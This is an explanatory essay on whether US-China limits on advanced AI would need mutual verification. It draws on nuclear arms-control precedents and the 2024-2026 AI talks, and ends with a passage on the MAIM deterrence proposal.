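# Does AI arms control require mutual verification? One-way transparency between rival states and ways to check compliance without disclosing model weights

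## Arms control, verification and the AI talks between the United States and China

Arms control is restraint between potential enemies in developing, holding or using a military capability. The two sides may write the restraint into a treaty, or each may hold back for as long as the other does. Most experience with arms control comes from the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 2020s, officials and researchers began to ask whether the United States and China could limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. They ran into the problem of how each government would know whether the other was complying, which had also defeated many nuclear proposals.

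### The vocabulary of verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing. Verification means judging, from that information and other evidence, whether the state is keeping an agreed rule. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States monitored Soviet tests by recording their tremors. To verify compliance, it had to judge whether a given tremor came from a blast above the limit, and American officials and seismologists argued about this for years.

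National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intercepts, which it uses without the other side's help. Under the 1972 SALT agreements, the first US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, each side counted the other's silos by satellite. An on-site inspection is a visit to a facility by foreign or international inspectors under agreed rules. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear sites. This made it an example of mutual verification, in which each party can check the other's compliance.

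One-way transparency means that one state can see a rival's capabilities but the rival cannot see the first state's. From 1956 to 1960, American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet bases from too high for Soviet fighters to reach, and the Soviet Union had no aircraft that could do the same over the United States.

Collateral information and breakout are two dangers that come up in almost every negotiation. Collateral information is what an inspector learns beyond what the job requires, such as clues to a warhead's design when the job is only to count warheads. Breakout is abandoning or breaching a limit fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond, for instance by loading stored warheads onto missiles that had room for more.

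States have disagreed over inspection since the first proposals to abolish nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would take over atomic energy in stages, with the United States giving up control of its own programme only as each stage of inspection came into force. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and working out how to enforce the ban afterwards. *The politics of verification*, a chapter that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published in the mid-1980s, traces the deadlock to the American belief that a promise to disarm was an empty gesture without assured control, and the Soviet belief that inspection without disarmament was espionage.

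Moscow had a point, because inspection and spying use the same methods. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the two countries would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and each would let the other's reconnaissance aircraft fly freely over its territory. The terms were equal, but the effects would have been very uneven, because the United States already had the weapons for a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces but lacked good information about where to aim them. The photographs that would have calmed American fears of a surprise attack would also have helped the United States choose targets.

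A state may demand inspection to block an agreement, or refuse it without planning to cheat. In the record that *The politics of verification* draws on, 20 of 22 American verification proposals included some intrusive procedure, against 6 of 9 Soviet ones. The higher American share doesn't necessarily mean the United States wanted inspection more. Gerard Smith, who led the American side in the SALT talks, wrote that President Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles, and that Nixon "must have known" the demand would probably fail. William Colby, a former CIA director, also doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would enjoy having Soviet colonels walk through its secret workshops.

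### Training, inference and model weights

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The core of the model is an enormous list of numbers called weights, which are set through training. During training, computers feed the model vast amounts of text and other data, compare its outputs with the correct ones, and repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs.

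The two differ greatly in scale. Engineers count training compute in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and a common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per weight for every fragment of training text. Take a model with one trillion weights and twenty trillion fragments of text:

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

If 100,000 chips each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run lasts about 35 days. Producing one fragment of output then takes roughly two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹², which is one sixty-trillionth of the training total. A large training run is therefore a concentrated industrial effort, while inference happens in small pieces for as long as anyone uses the model. The distinction is now somewhat less clear, because developers also train models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and those attempts are themselves inference.

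The weights are the most important secret to protect. At two bytes each, a trillion of them take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector who examines a warhead does not leave with one, but an inspector who copies the weights leaves with the whole model. The owner still has the original and may never notice. The copier needs chips to run the model and does not gain the skill to train its successor, but avoids the months and expense of training and can retrain the copy to remove the developer's safeguards. The collateral information from an AI inspection can therefore be the capability itself. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can already download, run and examine them, so there are no weights to protect.

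### What an AI agreement might limit

Proposals differ in what they would restrain, and each kind of rule gives an inspector something different to look for.

A cap on training compute would forbid any training run above a set number of operations. To check compliance, an outsider would need to know how many chips the other state has, how fast they work, how long they have been running, and whether they were training a model or serving users. Chips leave physical traces because they need factories, buildings and a great deal of electricity, but it is much harder to see what they are computing. A state could also exceed the cap at a smaller site by running fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, the 35-day run above would take a little under a year.

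Advance notice of large training runs requires less of the parties, since neither has to stop anything. The United States and the Soviet Union set a nuclear precedent in 1988, when they agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Satellites that detect the heat of a rocket would have caught an unannounced launch. A training run gives off no comparable signal, and it is harder to establish that a state has made no undeclared runs than to confirm one it has declared.

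Tests before release would shift attention from the data centre to the model. Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (roughly, "What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"; Caixin, 2026) that the two countries should now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. To verify such a rule, someone has to run or watch the tests, see the results, and make sure that the model tested is the one the developer puts into service. A rule that applies only before release would also leave a gap, because a company or an army can use a model internally for months without releasing it.

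Limits on military use of AI may be the hardest to check, because checking them requires observing how decisions are made. Satellite images can't distinguish a missile battery that fires on an officer's order from one that fires on a model's output. The difference lies in software and procedures that armed forces classify, and a software update can remove it overnight.

### The talks so far

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government meeting on AI on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to setting up the table, and finds no substantive agreement in the public record. More than two years passed without another meeting, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given the pace of the technology. In Beijing in May 2026,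 President Trump and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The talks resumed in September as part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Ministry of Commerce described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents.

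The two governments announced their AI dialogue in different words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with a next exchange "by November 2026" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with a next exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not only for systems that outperform people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the State Council's text and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) kept to "AI". A treaty would have to define the systems it covers, and the two governments have not yet settled on a shared term.

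The United States and China have not publicly defined an incident. The White House fact sheet contains no definition, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, has given some hints. In September he wanted the two sides to reach a shared view of the main risks, and named runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, alongside the direct channel for serious incidents.

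Discussing how to test AI models falls far short of letting the other side test yours, and the US government has tried to keep the talks modest. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The news aggregator BigGo Finance reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The Chinese account gives even less detail. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S.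 relations*, Xiong (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence".

The leaders met, but it is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue. Neither Bessent's account of the summit nor the Chinese one mentions a separate session, and on 24 November a Caixin caption still described the next round as set for that month. No result of such a round is known. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

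The two governments have announced no verification measures. Before the Shenzhen summit, Lonergan (2026) noted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September deal came without enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. She concluded that it was not arms control and classed it with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and lower the risk of accidental escalation. That seems right, and nothing reported from Shenzhen changes it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a similarly modest approach, with regular meetings and a narrow scope, drawing on the forum in which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea.

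### Three positions and four questions

If the United States and China ever move from discussing AI to limiting it, they will have to decide how to check compliance. There are three broad views on how they should do this. One is that checks must run both ways, because neither state will keep to a burdensome limit, or open its own laboratories, unless it can see that the other is doing the same. Another is that an agreement can hold without inspections if each side has its own reasons to comply and can learn enough from outside to notice a serious breach. The third is that the stronger state should inspect its rival while keeping its own models closed, because anything it reveals could help the rival catch up.

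Four questions divide them:

1. Does one-way transparency make a rivalry more dangerous, and if so, under what conditions?
2. Can a state detect a breach of an AI limit from outside, with its own satellites, sensors and intercepts?
3. Can a state show that it is complying without disclosing its model weights?
4. Could inspectors examine the United States and China on equal terms, given how differently the two countries build and guard their AI?

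## The case that an AI agreement needs verification on both sides

Supporters of mutual verification argue that secretly pressing ahead becomes more valuable once a rival has agreed to hold back. This argument doesn't assume that either government is especially dishonest.

### When cheating pays

Suppose two states agree to cap AI training. Let G be what a state gains by breaching the cap undetected, and L what it loses if the other side catches it, for instance through sanctions. If the other side catches a breach with probability p, the cheat can expect to gain

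(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating therefore pays unless

p > G / (G + L)

If a state gains G = 10 from cheating undetected and loses L = 5 when caught, the chance of detection must exceed 10/15, or two thirds, to make cheating a losing bet. At a 50% chance of detection, cheating still gains the state 2.5 on average.

A decisive lead in AI would raise G. A government might believe that the first country to automate AI research will pull permanently ahead, and put G at 100. With L still at 5, the threshold rises to 100/105, or about 95%. If each inspection has an independent one-in-five chance of exposing a breach, five inspections would pass a threshold of two thirds, but passing 95% takes fourteen. A harsher penalty could replace the extra inspections, since raising L to 50 brings the threshold back to two thirds. But a state with a decisive lead may be very hard to punish, so L could shrink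 as G grows.

Nobody can measure G for AI, and these numbers are only illustrations. But the logic fits how governments have treated other weapons. States took decades to agree to ban chemical weapons because they first had to work out how to verify the ban, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. States banned biological weapons in 1972 without any verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The Soviet Union signed that ban and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. Harack and colleagues expect governments to want a high degree of certainty about AI, given its potential strategic value.

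### Detection in time to respond

The inequality assumes that a state gains nothing from cheating once the other side finds out. In practice, a state caught late may keep part of the gain. If it keeps half, with G at 10 and L at 5, the penalty only cancels what it kept, so cheating is still worthwhile unless detection is certain. If G is 100 and L is still 5, a state that keeps a tenth of the gain is better off cheating even if detection is certain.

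Detection therefore has to come before breakout. Harack and colleagues note that in nuclear inspection, the time a state would need to build a bomb affects how often inspectors have to visit. AI could leave much less time. A 35-day training run could start and finish between two quarterly inspections, and closing the data centre afterwards wouldn't remove a model its owner had already copied onto a portable drive.

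Fast detection also makes restraint easier to sustain. Game theorists model the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. If the game repeats, restraint can survive because cheating now brings retaliation later. Harack and colleagues argue that quick detection and response bring retaliation sooner, which gives even fairly impatient governments a reason to comply.

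The state that receives the warning must also be able to act on it. It could impose sanctions, restart its own training or sabotage the offending data centre. If it has scrapped its chips and dispersed its researchers, a few weeks' notice is of little use.

This standard is demanding, but it does not require perfect detection. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, said in 1988 testimony about a missile treaty that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, asked whether the United States would detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit.

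### Why one side's checks are not enough

Suppose American intelligence would catch a Chinese breach 90% of the time, while Chinese intelligence would catch an American one only 30% of the time. Suppose also that a state gains G = 10 from an undetected breach and loses L = 5 from a detected one. China can then expect to lose 3.5 by cheating, so it has good reason to comply, but the United States can expect to gain 5.5.

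Chinese officials can make the same calculation. Even if Washington fully intends to comply, Beijing cannot confirm it, so its own restraint seems to benefit a rival that is probably cheating. It may refuse to sign, or sign and keep a secret programme. America's ability to monitor China doesn't solve this, because China lacks information about America. An honest United States would want China to be able to check, since it could then prove its compliance. Harack and colleagues count proving compliance among the main purposes of verification, along with detecting and deterring breaches.

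Reciprocal inspection is also easier for leaders to defend at home. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and senators who distrust China would want more than a president's assurance. Chinese leaders face no comparable vote, but without reciprocal inspection they would be asking their armed forces and security services to give up a capability that a rival might be keeping.

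In 2018, when the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said any inspections should take place in both countries (The Moscow Times, 2018). He accused Washington of "extremely intrusive" attempts to examine Russian rocket manufacturing, and complained that the Americans had refused to let Russians look inside US submarines under another treaty. Russia may simply have wanted an excuse to hide the missile, but a one-sided inspection would have made refusal easier to justify.

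Equal access is also risky, because inspectors may learn secrets they don't need. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled how this risk can prevent a deal that both sides would otherwise want.

### The INF Treaty and New START

Two nuclear treaties are the main precedents for mutual verification. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 they had eliminated 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

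Each side first checked the other's declared numbers in a round of baseline inspections. Over 60 days in the summer of 1988, American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. American teams carried out more because the Soviet Union had declared 133 facilities and the United States 31. The procedures were the same for both. General Vladimir Medvedev, who ran the Soviet inspectorate, said that inspectors named the site only after arriving in the country. Their hosts then had nine hours to get them there, and the inspectors had up to 24 hours to check the weapons.

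Each side also had a quota of 185 short-notice inspections: 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each could station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one missile plant in the other's country. The Americans watched the gate at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, and the Soviets watched one at Magna, Utah. Over 13 years the United States conducted 851 inspections of all kinds, and the Soviet Union and its successor states conducted 540.

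The inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, although the ban on the missiles had no end date. Russia probably began developing a prohibited cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's November 2018 statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*, American intelligence agencies took six years to conclude that Russia had broken the treaty, though the early test flights may have been too short to count as a violation. The United States announced its finding in 2014. By late 2018 Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile, and the treaty ended when the United States withdrew in August 2019.

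Inspections might have missed the 9M729 even if they had continued. The treaty allowed short-notice visits only to designated sites, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains, and a state that wanted to cheat could work elsewhere. The case is better evidence for the importance of responding to a breach, because the United States went on discussing this one for years after finding it, while Russia deployed the missile.

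New START, which took effect in 2011, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Both countries had met the limits by 2018, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the negotiators settled the details of each side's 18 yearly inspections, down to the inspectors' flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, said both countries had grown used to having their strategic forces "laid bare to the other side".

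The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States then had much less evidence about whether Russia was keeping to the limits. An American assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but the United States never formally replied. The treaty expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

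New START gave each country reliable information about the other's forces for about a decade. It also showed that one party can quickly end that access for reasons unrelated to the weapons. An AI agreement would have the same weakness, and a breach could become decisive far sooner.

### What supporters want for AI

Harack and colleagues argue that countries could pool resources for a joint AI project today without elaborate checks, because working together would reveal most of what each needs to know. Rules about what data centres compute are much harder to verify. For these, they propose that the parties inspect each other's hardware, supported by a neutral data centre that they would build and secure together and where neither could see the other's data. They think a few years of serious work could make this possible.

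The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is less than a hundredth the size of the 35-day run described earlier. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved them in writing.

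Within 120 days, each country would have to list every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move those chips into declared facilities. The limit is low so that a small undeclared cluster couldn't break the ban quickly. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Gathering the chips would make them easier to monitor and, in a crisis, to bomb. The drafters consider this vulnerability an advantage because the threat of bombing would discourage countries from breaking out of the agreement.

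Scher and colleagues chose such strict rules because they expect even willing participants to distrust each other. The United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips, so each would run its own verification effort, and the treaty's technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both. Inspectors would also need more access than they had at Votkinsk, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving the plant but couldn't go inside. A data centre's heat and power use offer some clues about what its chips are doing, but Scher and colleagues doubt that these would be enough.

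The draft has a serious gap in its rules for suspected secret sites. A country could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the executive council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its initial members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Obstruction is harder under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it.

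Staff at frontier AI companies made a much more modest request on 28 July 2026. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools the world would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, when the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

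The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and their joint statement doesn't mention verification. It does warn that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem verification is supposed to solve. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whose comments Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, made the connection by calling for the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, argues that verification would let both countries pace development without naively trusting each other, though Amodo has an interest in the answer because it builds verification tools. The statement is good evidence that many AI workers want the option to slow down together, but it doesn't show that they agree on inspections.

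### Does verification only work where states already want restraint?

Sceptics can argue from both nuclear treaties that inspections depend on good relations and disappear when governments need them most. Moscow resisted intrusive inspections for about forty years and accepted them only under Gorbachev, who wanted to wind down the arms race. Russia later ended them when relations collapsed over Ukraine.

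Supporters can accept much of this history. Verification can help a government that would stop only if its rival did too, though it can't persuade one that would rather race even against a rival that has demonstrably stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players want mutual restraint and still end up cheating, because neither can rely on the other. Gorbachev's change of policy made the INF Treaty possible, but the Reagan administration still had to convince the Senate, which approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 after hearing how the inspections would work.

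It isn't clear that the United States and China are in this position on AI. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals depend on political will, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to halt development. The talks in 2026 haven't produced a limit that anyone could verify. But inspection systems take years to build, so if the two governments start only once they want a deal, they could be willing to stop development but still unable to check each other.

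## The case that an agreement can hold without inspections

Governments have sometimes lost a useful limit by insisting on inspections. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would allow two or three. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground testing stayed legal, and over the following decades they set off more than a thousand nuclear explosions that way. A full ban with three inspections a year would surely have led to fewer tests, though some small ones might have gone undetected.

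Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that a state needs only to judge that the other side benefits from an arms control deal, and that arms control never rested on blind trust. They also warn that political pressure for more transparency than a deal needs can wreck the deal, since an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

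AI may make this problem worse. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". They argue that its civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to pry into both military and economic secrets.

### Why a state might comply unwatched

A state may keep a rule out of self-interest, because it would have behaved that way anyway. If it would gain nothing from an undetected breach, it has no reason to cheat.

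Under reciprocity, one side takes a step, waits for the other to match it, and reverses course if the other doesn't. Small steps limit how much a state can gain by cheating at any one time. In the earlier example, a state that gained 10 from an undetected breach and lost 5 when caught would cheat unless the chance of detection exceeded two thirds. If the parties divide the same restraint into ten steps worth 1 each, and a state still loses 5 when caught, the threshold for each step falls to one sixth. This helps less if a state can secretly cheat on all ten steps at once, or if the gain can't be divided, as with a finished AI model.

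A state can also watch its rival from outside with its own intelligence services and threaten to respond to a breach by building more weapons, leaving the agreement or punishing the offender.

### Battleships and missile silos

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed to build no new ships of these types for ten years. Each government had to tell the others when it began building a replacement ship and how much the ship would displace, but the treaty did not provide for inspections.

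The five governments that signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 wanted to save money, and Japan was spending close to a third of its budget on its navy. They also had little to fear from a sudden breach, because a battleship took about three years to build in one of a few large shipyards, which gave the others time to start ships of their own. The five countries scrapped dozens of ships, and the caps on battleships held until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

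Countries cheated on the Washington Naval Treaty where outsiders couldn't easily see it. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons, and Italy and Japan both built heavier ones. Britain got good evidence only by luck, in 1936, when the damaged Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs. The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so the navies began competing in those instead. Once Japan was free of the limits, it built the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever launched, behind screens of rope matting. American intelligence underestimated the ship for most of the Second World War.

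The SALT agreements of 1972 are a better test of whether intelligence backed by a threat can sustain an agreement. The United States froze its land-based long-range missile launchers at 1,054 and the Soviet Union froze its own at 1,618. Both also capped the launchers on their submarines and limited missile defences in a separate treaty. Neither could inspect the other. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what the satellites were meant to count, and a joint commission met to discuss complaints.

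The Soviet side objected in the commission to shelters that American crews had put over missile silos during construction, and the United States eventually changed them. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling old launchers to make room for new submarines, and then caught up. Egel and Vaynman also recount later, more serious violations. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the missile defence treaty, and it encrypted missile test data that the later SALT II agreement required it to leave readable. Neither agreement collapsed over these violations, and the two countries went on to negotiate the INF Treaty while the disputes were still open.

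However, satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. The 1972 SALT I agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries added thousands during the 1970s by fitting several to each missile. SALT I therefore supports both sides of the debate over inspections, since the limits that satellites could check held, but the arms race shifted to warheads, which satellites could not count.

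### The unilateral cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and eight days later Gorbachev announced similar cuts. These promises, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, had no treaty, agreed numbers or inspections. By contrast, the two countries had just spent nine years negotiating START, a long-range weapons treaty with elaborate verification.

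The speed mattered because the Soviet Union was falling apart and thousands of small warheads were scattered across its republics. By May 1992 Moscow had moved them all to Russia, and by July the United States had finished withdrawing its own weapons from ships and its ground-launched ones from overseas.

Reciprocity helped, but self-interest probably mattered more. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so the United States had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany, and neither government wanted a warhead to end up with a rebel general. Some of the promises held less well once those pressures eased. American officials have accused Russia since the 2000s of keeping ground-launched weapons it promised to eliminate. Russia has denied breaking its word, and outsiders can't settle the matter because nobody ever counted the warheads. American estimates of Russia's remaining tactical weapons range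 from about 1,000 to 2,000, which is very imprecise but far below the 1991 stockpile.

### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The strongest evidence against an agreement without inspections comes from biological weapons. Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them, but it had no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

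The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From the 1970s, a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height, developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

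Defenders of uninspected agreements can reasonably reply that the United States gave up germ weapons because it thought they added little to its nuclear forces, so it would have had little reason to want them back had it known about the Soviet programme. Inspectors might also have missed the programme, since a plant that makes vaccines can also make weapons. UN inspectors had sweeping powers in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and it still took them until 1995 to get Iraq to admit it had produced biological weapons.

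But the reply covers only the American side. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been sure the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind after touring the old American sites in December 1991. Inspections might have removed one justification for the Soviet programme, though perhaps they would not have ended it. The reply also depends on the honest party not wanting the weapon, but the United States and China both want advanced AI very much.

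### The pledge on military decisions

The agreement that Treasury Secretary Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 is the closest thing the two countries have to an AI rule without inspections. His wording leaves its scope unclear. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that targeted a single tank without human involvement would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

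The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints a statement that Xi, Trump and Putin issued the same day. The statement repeats that a nuclear war must never be fought but doesn't mention AI. Nine days later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

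Inspectors would struggle to check a rule requiring human involvement in targeting, even with full access. An officer who approves 600 targets in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. He is involved, but he may be approving whatever the software suggests. The logs would show inspectors that someone pressed a button, but not whether he had thought about the decision. A peacetime visit also wouldn't show what a commander would do in a war if jamming cut the link to the operator and the weapon could only work autonomously.

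Self-interest might sustain an agreement better than inspectors would, at least for the gravest decisions. Leaders don't want software to start a war they didn't choose, whatever the other side does. China, Lonergan notes, warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. The incentive to keep humans in control is much weaker in air defence or drone combat, where waiting for a human can mean losing.

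### The Brookings case against bargaining

In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) go further and argue that the AI talks shouldn't be an arms control negotiation at all. They are responding to Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on America's. They also think the industry analyst Paul Triolo expects too much too soon in hoping that the two governments will define red lines for uses such as AI-enabled cyber operations.

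Under one proposal, American and Chinese technical experts would meet regularly to compare how they test models and to reduce risks such as cyberattacks, weapons misuse and dangerous errors in critical infrastructure. The proposal borrows the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each country adopts a safeguard because it finds the safeguard useful, not in exchange for a concession. The model is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the proposal, the two governments negotiated when and where to announce that policy, but each would have followed it regardless.

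There are practical reasons for this modesty. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 AI talks in Geneva failed partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade. China is also wary of formal arms control. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) note in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted American efforts to draw it into nuclear talks, arguing that its own arsenal is much smaller.

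But parallel action can't produce restraint that a government would accept only if its rival did too, such as pausing a training run. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out that kind of trade, though they allow that red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides trust each other more. Their argument is a good reason not to hold up today's talks over inspections, but it doesn't show that a cap on training would hold without inspections.

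### Sabotage instead of inspection

Deterrence could restrain rivals that have signed no agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would covertly sabotage the project and, if that failed, attack it openly. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. The three argued that the great powers were already in roughly this position.

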